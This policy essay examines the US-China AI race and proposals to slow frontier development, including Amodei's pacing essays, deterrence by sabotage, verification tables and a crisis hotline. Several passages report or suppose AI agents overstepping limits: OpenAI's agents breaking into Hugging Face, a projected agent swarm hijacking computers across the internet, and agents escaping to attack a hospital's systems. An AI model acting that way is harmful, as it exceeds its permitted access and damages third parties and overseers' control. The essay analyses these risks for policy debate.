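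Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil its training runs, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Because every government would know this, none would try. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would explain in advance what would provoke each response, build data centers far from cities, and let others see inside them.

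Two of the proposal's three authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had earlier urged Washington to beat China in AI. They still want the United States to compete hard in chips, weapons and the economy, but they reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think China would try to stop it before it was finished.

However, the threat of sabotage may be an unreliable way to keep the peace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it works only if both governments believe in the threat and understand what would trigger it. If AI improved cyberdefense enough to stop hackers, missiles would be the only remaining means of sabotage. Better algorithms could also let a country train powerful models without the huge data centers that make easy targets. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over a project that looked harmless, though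 they think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and could already cause a war.

Other scholars think faster progress might make war less likely. In an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that speeding up AGI development could make relations between rival states more stable, for example by helping governments monitor arms agreements and avoid misjudging each other. Miles Brundage's essay in the same volume is titled "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster". The benefits Kreps hopes for would come once AI exists and works well, but the danger of a preventive attack comes earlier, while one side is pulling ahead.

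### Safer ways to stay ahead

A country can widen or protect its lead without going faster. Better security at American laboratories would make China take longer to copy a model, and chip controls would slow Chinese developers without speeding up American ones. Both are more direct ways than going faster to give Americans the spare months Aschenbrenner wants.

These measures also have drawbacks, but they don't involve rushing an unsafe system into use. Katzke and Futerman warn that strict security could drive away talented researchers, and that gathering a project in one guarded place would make it easier to attack. Chip controls could help Huawei in the long run, and if they worked too well, Chinese leaders might see them as part of an American bid for domination.

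Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety methods with China, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized people from using nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would be riskier in one respect, because a method that makes AI more obedient could also make it more useful to an army.

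Washington could also prepare in case it comes second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This strategy is not meant to win the race or slow anyone down. If it worked, both a Chinese lead and an American decision to take more time would be less dangerous.

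A joint agreement to slow down would remove more of the danger than any of these measures, if both countries kept it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they would, because armies want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that checks on compliance needn't be perfect when both sides would lose so much in a race.

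The hardest case is one in which China would race at full speed whatever the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether the United States should race in that case. They think it is unrealistic, because Chinese leaders will base their decision partly on what Americans do.

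## Could the United States slow down without losing to China?

In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies said they wanted to slow down. President Trump refused to help, partly because of China. This reversed the usual roles, since companies had spent years warning Washington that America must not lose time.

People inside the companies had been asking for a slower pace for months. In July, 1,134 laboratory employees signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Noah Smith, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory could control AI well enough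 to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### Amodei's two essays

On September 12, Dario Amodei published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and this could happen faster than people can understand the results. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

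Amodei wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make such dangers worse. He cited China mainly as a reason not to stop altogether. His argument fits the domestic explanation fairly well, and he has felt those incentives himself.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults researchers need to study, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

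His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking the law.
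3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. His most specific idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

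### How long can a leader wait?

In his September essay, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead by holding China back. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic had already argued that democracies could get a commanding lead through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI. In his November essay, Amodei supports three bills to that end, including the AI Overwatch Act, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

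But a lead of three months may allow a delay of more than three months, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models came later. Call the American lead *L*, and suppose that American companies delay by *d* months. If Chinese companies end up delayed by a fraction *f* of that, the Americans stay in front as long as *d* is less than *L* + *fd*, which means:

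d < L/(1 − f)

The table shows the longest delay, in months, that would leave the two countries level.

| American lead | Chinese progress unaffected (*f* = 0) | China delayed half as much (*f* = 0.5) | China delayed three-quarters as much (*f* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

Recent tests of published models put the American lead at roughly three to seven months, and DeepSeek's founder gave his investors a range that starts at twelve. Nobody has measured *f*, the degree to which China's progress depends on America's. It is probably above zero, since distillation needs an American model to copy, and below one, since Chinese laboratories make discoveries of their own. With a three-month lead, Amodei could get his extra year only if China's progress depended very heavily on America's.

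The waiting period is a smaller request. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even a three-month lead would cover the first delay, but it wouldn't cover the second unless China slowed too. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would postpone the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these estimated delays are the middle of wide ranges, and they come from a model of something that has never happened.

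Lifland thinks the larger problem is that safety would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei expects to need a year or two of slower progress, which he can hope to get mostly through domestic rules and chip controls, but a ten-year slowdown would require an agreement with Beijing.

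### The replies from the companies and Washington

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He also told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of their companies, did not express support.

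Trump answered the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. A day later he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the danger "a hoax".

Trump gave two reasons for refusing to slow down, competition with China and his claim that the danger is a hoax. Either would be enough without the other, so his refusal is weak evidence that China decided the matter.

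House Speaker Mike Johnson cited China more directly, telling CNN that China would overtake America if there were a moratorium, and that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Of all the replies, his comes closest to what the rivalry explanation predicts, which is that politicians will reject regulation and cite a foreign competitor as the reason.

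Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position was harder to classify. In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In October he complained of "alarmism without solutions" and said that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". But when an interviewer asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, had said much the same to Amodei and Altman: "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

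If Bessent and Sacks believed that losing a few months would let China dominate the world, they should have urged the companies to keep going. Perhaps they didn't expect the companies to slow down, or didn't think a short delay would be decisive. Either way, Washington was declining to help the companies stop together, but it wasn't ordering them to hurry.

Amodei had already said he wanted that help because one company slowing down alone wouldn't be enough. The timescales support him, since a company that stops for a month can lose its place to an American competitor only days behind it, well before the country loses its three-month lead over China.

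The government has also imposed short delays. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because the United States has no AI safety law. China made no concession in return, and the United States kept its lead.

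### Does the plan serve Anthropic?

Sacks said that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", an early leader's attempt to get rules that hold back newer rivals. Trump said nearly the opposite, that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". They can't both be right about the same rules, but Sacks could be right about mild ones and Trump about severe ones.

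Karpf makes the criticism more carefully, pointing out that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the government would be requiring other companies to adopt tests and audits Anthropic already uses. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because they would sit among Anthropic's staff, do similar work for a fraction of the pay, and eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have the force of law behind them. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

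Amodei's November essay answers some of this. He now wants the law to require evaluators and to let the government block a company from releasing or even training a model. He also wrote that obeying the new law shouldn't shield a company from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. These positions weaken Sacks's suggestion that fear of lawsuits was behind the whole campaign, since a company with that fear might be expected to ask for protection. Amodei's plan for chips still suits Anthropic's business, though.

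Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the sequel had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted more. Lifland supports the proposals on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, and calls the essay a step in the right direction. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, arguing that by trying to be both the best company and the safest, it pushes its competitors to be more careful but also to go faster.

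### Does it help China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks that Amodei would give up both ways to win: reaching superintelligence first and making the open-weight model that everybody else builds on. Inspections, tests before release and the power to withdraw a model all depend on somebody staying in charge of it, and nobody is in charge of a model that anyone can download. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

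Leavy makes a good point about open models, but China took the lead in them while American companies were going as fast as they could. A speed limit could also be written to spare most American open models, because the best of them is about six months behind the frontier. Amodei's waiting period, for example, applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but criticizes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long, since a better model doesn't mine minerals or build drone factories. Amodei's essay also treats AI as something that may escape human control when Americans build it, but as an obedient weapon when China has it. Amodei does say that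 Chinese projects would risk losing control too, but he describes that risk as one "that US companies are carefully preventing", even though their failure to prevent it largely prompted his essay.

### What American pressure did to Chinese AI

Amodei's plan depends on chip controls to lengthen the US lead, so China's response to them matters. Research suggests that the controls pushed Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for wider effects in policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

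Programmers on GitHub "fork" a project when they copy it in order to change it. Around major American policy events, such as new export controls, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The Chinese increase was about twelve times the American one, though it amounted to only about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

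After the 2022 export controls, Chinese researchers shifted toward work that saves computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, one of the slower chips Nvidia designed for China. Moonshot and Z.ai became more open with their models over the same period.

None of this proves that the controls were the cause, and Jin and colleagues speak only of an association. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and programmers everywhere became more interested in language models. Comparing Chinese projects with American ones helps account for this, but something else particular to China might explain the difference. The Chinese government was already promoting open-source software in its previous Five-Year Plan, before the controls existed. A company that trails the leader also has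 an ordinary commercial reason to give its model away, because it will struggle to charge much for a weaker product.

The controls probably strengthened habits that Chinese companies were already forming. They still seem to have slowed China where chips matter most, since its companies remain short of computing power. But they also gave Chinese companies more reason to make efficient models that anyone can run, which Washington now sees as a separate threat. In September Bessent told Congress that America needed more open models to compete with China's (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

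### What Beijing says about racing and slowing

Within days, China's Foreign Ministry pushed back on the American companies' calls to slow down, warned against "fear-mongering", and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", Caputo and Curi report. Earlier in the year, Xi Jinping had told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference to encourage open-source development and sharing.

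Statements like these, and the state media reports that repeat them, are poor evidence of what Beijing intends, because they reflect what it wants foreigners to hear. "Open and inclusive" is also a good slogan for China, whose companies give their models away and want developing countries to use them.

Still, the ministry's reply is evidence against the assumption that China would gladly slow down if America did. The country that is behind has less to gain from a freeze, because the leader keeps its lead if both sides slow equally. Amodei also wants to deny China chips at the same time, so Chinese officials could easily hear this as an invitation to accept second place. Noah Smith argues that an agreement would require China to be properly frightened of AI too. The Chinese government dismisses the warnings as fear-mongering, so it doesn't seem frightened, at least in public.

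### Can a race begin as a story?

Liu and Widder, who compared official and public discussion of DeepSeek in the United States and China in a 2026 study, argue that talk of a race helps create one. They say people use such talk to justify spending, then cite the spending as proof that there is a race.

Talk of the race certainly spreads among American leaders, and it can spread without any new information about China. Bessent said in early September that nothing else would matter if China won. A few days later Amodei wrote that "I agree with Secretary Bessent" about the grave danger of a Chinese lead, and argued that this danger limited how far American companies could slow down. The next day, Johnson cited the race as a reason not to regulate those companies.

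The link between talk of a race and spending is weaker, since the largest American companies would probably have built most of their data centers without such talk. Liu and Widder's argument is stronger for governments. American officials who believed that AGI might settle the balance of power restricted chip exports to China. China then worked harder to make its own chips, and American officials can now point to Huawei's progress and China's open models as signs of a determined rival.

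The United States and China are not yet racing each other to build AGI. If Beijing pooled its chips because it feared an American breakthrough, the race would become real, even if Americans had been wrong about China when they first described one. Recognizing that mistake would not be enough for either side to get out of the race safely.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments kept talking while they described each other as rivals. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Stan, they discussed AI agents that go out of control and the danger of non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. These are the easiest subjects for rivals to discuss, because neither country gains if a terrorist makes a virus.

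During Xi's visit, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised it in his November essay. The hotline may have been little more than an intention at first, since Stan wrote in early October that the United States still planned to propose a system for warning China about serious incidents.

A hotline could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. But a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if each government is willing to admit its companies' failures to a rival. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have warranted a call, because both the attacker and the victim were American companies.

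When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and on human involvement in military decisions. Neither phrase bans a capability, requires models to pass a test, or limits how fast anyone can develop AI. "Human involvement" could mean that an officer studies every target or that an officer approves a computer's list of a thousand targets, so both armies could probably accept the phrase without changing anything.

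Trump had already said in late September, around the time of the state visit, that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China. His government was therefore willing to exchange warnings with Beijing, but not to accept joint limits.

### What inspectors could check

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and admits that verification is a serious problem with authoritarian governments. It would be a problem for both countries, because Chinese inspectors with the access of an OpenAI employee could learn how to build OpenAI's models, and American inspectors could do the same at DeepSeek. How much access inspectors would need depends on what the two countries promise.

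| Promise | How the other country could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Build no data centers above a certain size | Satellite images of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Limit the computing power spent on AI research | Inspectors who can see what the chips are doing | Describe research as ordinary service to customers, or rent chips abroad |
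| Wait before using a new model to build the next one | People working inside the company | Keep the new model secret |
| Release new models less often | Anyone can see the releases | Carry on using better models internally |

The easiest promises to check are the least useful. A company that releases nothing for a year can still use its secret models to build better ones, which is what worries Amodei. Satellites could easily check a limit on data centers, but the limit would do little about chips already running.

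A limit on research computing looks like the best compromise. Lifland prefers such caps to Amodei's idea of blocking powerful models until their safety has improved enough. Experts can't yet measure safety well enough to settle disputes over that standard, and two suspicious governments would argue about it even more than an American company and its regulator would. The governments could at least count chips, but they would still have to agree on the size of the caps. An equal cap would restrict the United States much more, since it has far more computing power, while a cap proportional to each side's current computing power would make the American advantage permanent.

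With a lead of several months, the United States could miss some cheating on an agreement to slow down and still stay ahead, as long as it noticed before China caught up. That margin would disappear if AI started improving itself so quickly that a few weeks of hidden work could produce years of ordinary progress, so an agreement would be easier to reach before then.

### If China agreed

Suppose Beijing accepted a cap on research computing and let in inspectors, who confirmed that Chinese companies were complying. If rivalry with China is what makes America hurry, Washington should then take the offer, because it would keep its lead without its main reason to rush. Officials could grant the antitrust waiver, and politicians like Johnson could pass a safety law without losing a race to China.

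If domestic forces set the pace, the agreement would change much less. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be days apart, and their investors would still want revenue to grow. People who had opposed regulation because of China would oppose it because of jobs, medical cures or the stock market. Trump wouldn't need a new argument, since he already says the danger is a hoax.

A good test of whether China is the only obstacle to an American slowdown is whether Washington would bargain over how to check compliance or refuse to discuss a deal at all. Its response to a Chinese promise would reveal less. Americans might not believe a promise without inspectors, and even with inspectors, a politician could always say that China was cheating. Trump's remark in September was a refusal, which counts somewhat against the idea that China is the only obstacle. But he could answer that no inspection would ever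 be good enough, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry hadn't shown any interest in slowing down either.

Under the domestic explanation, company leaders could be hurrying mainly because they fear one another or mainly for the money. In the first case they would probably welcome a rule that binds them all, as Amodei and Altman say they would, but in the second they would probably praise the idea and then fight the details. Congress could find out which is true without China's cooperation by passing a 60-day waiting period, which is shorter than the current American lead.
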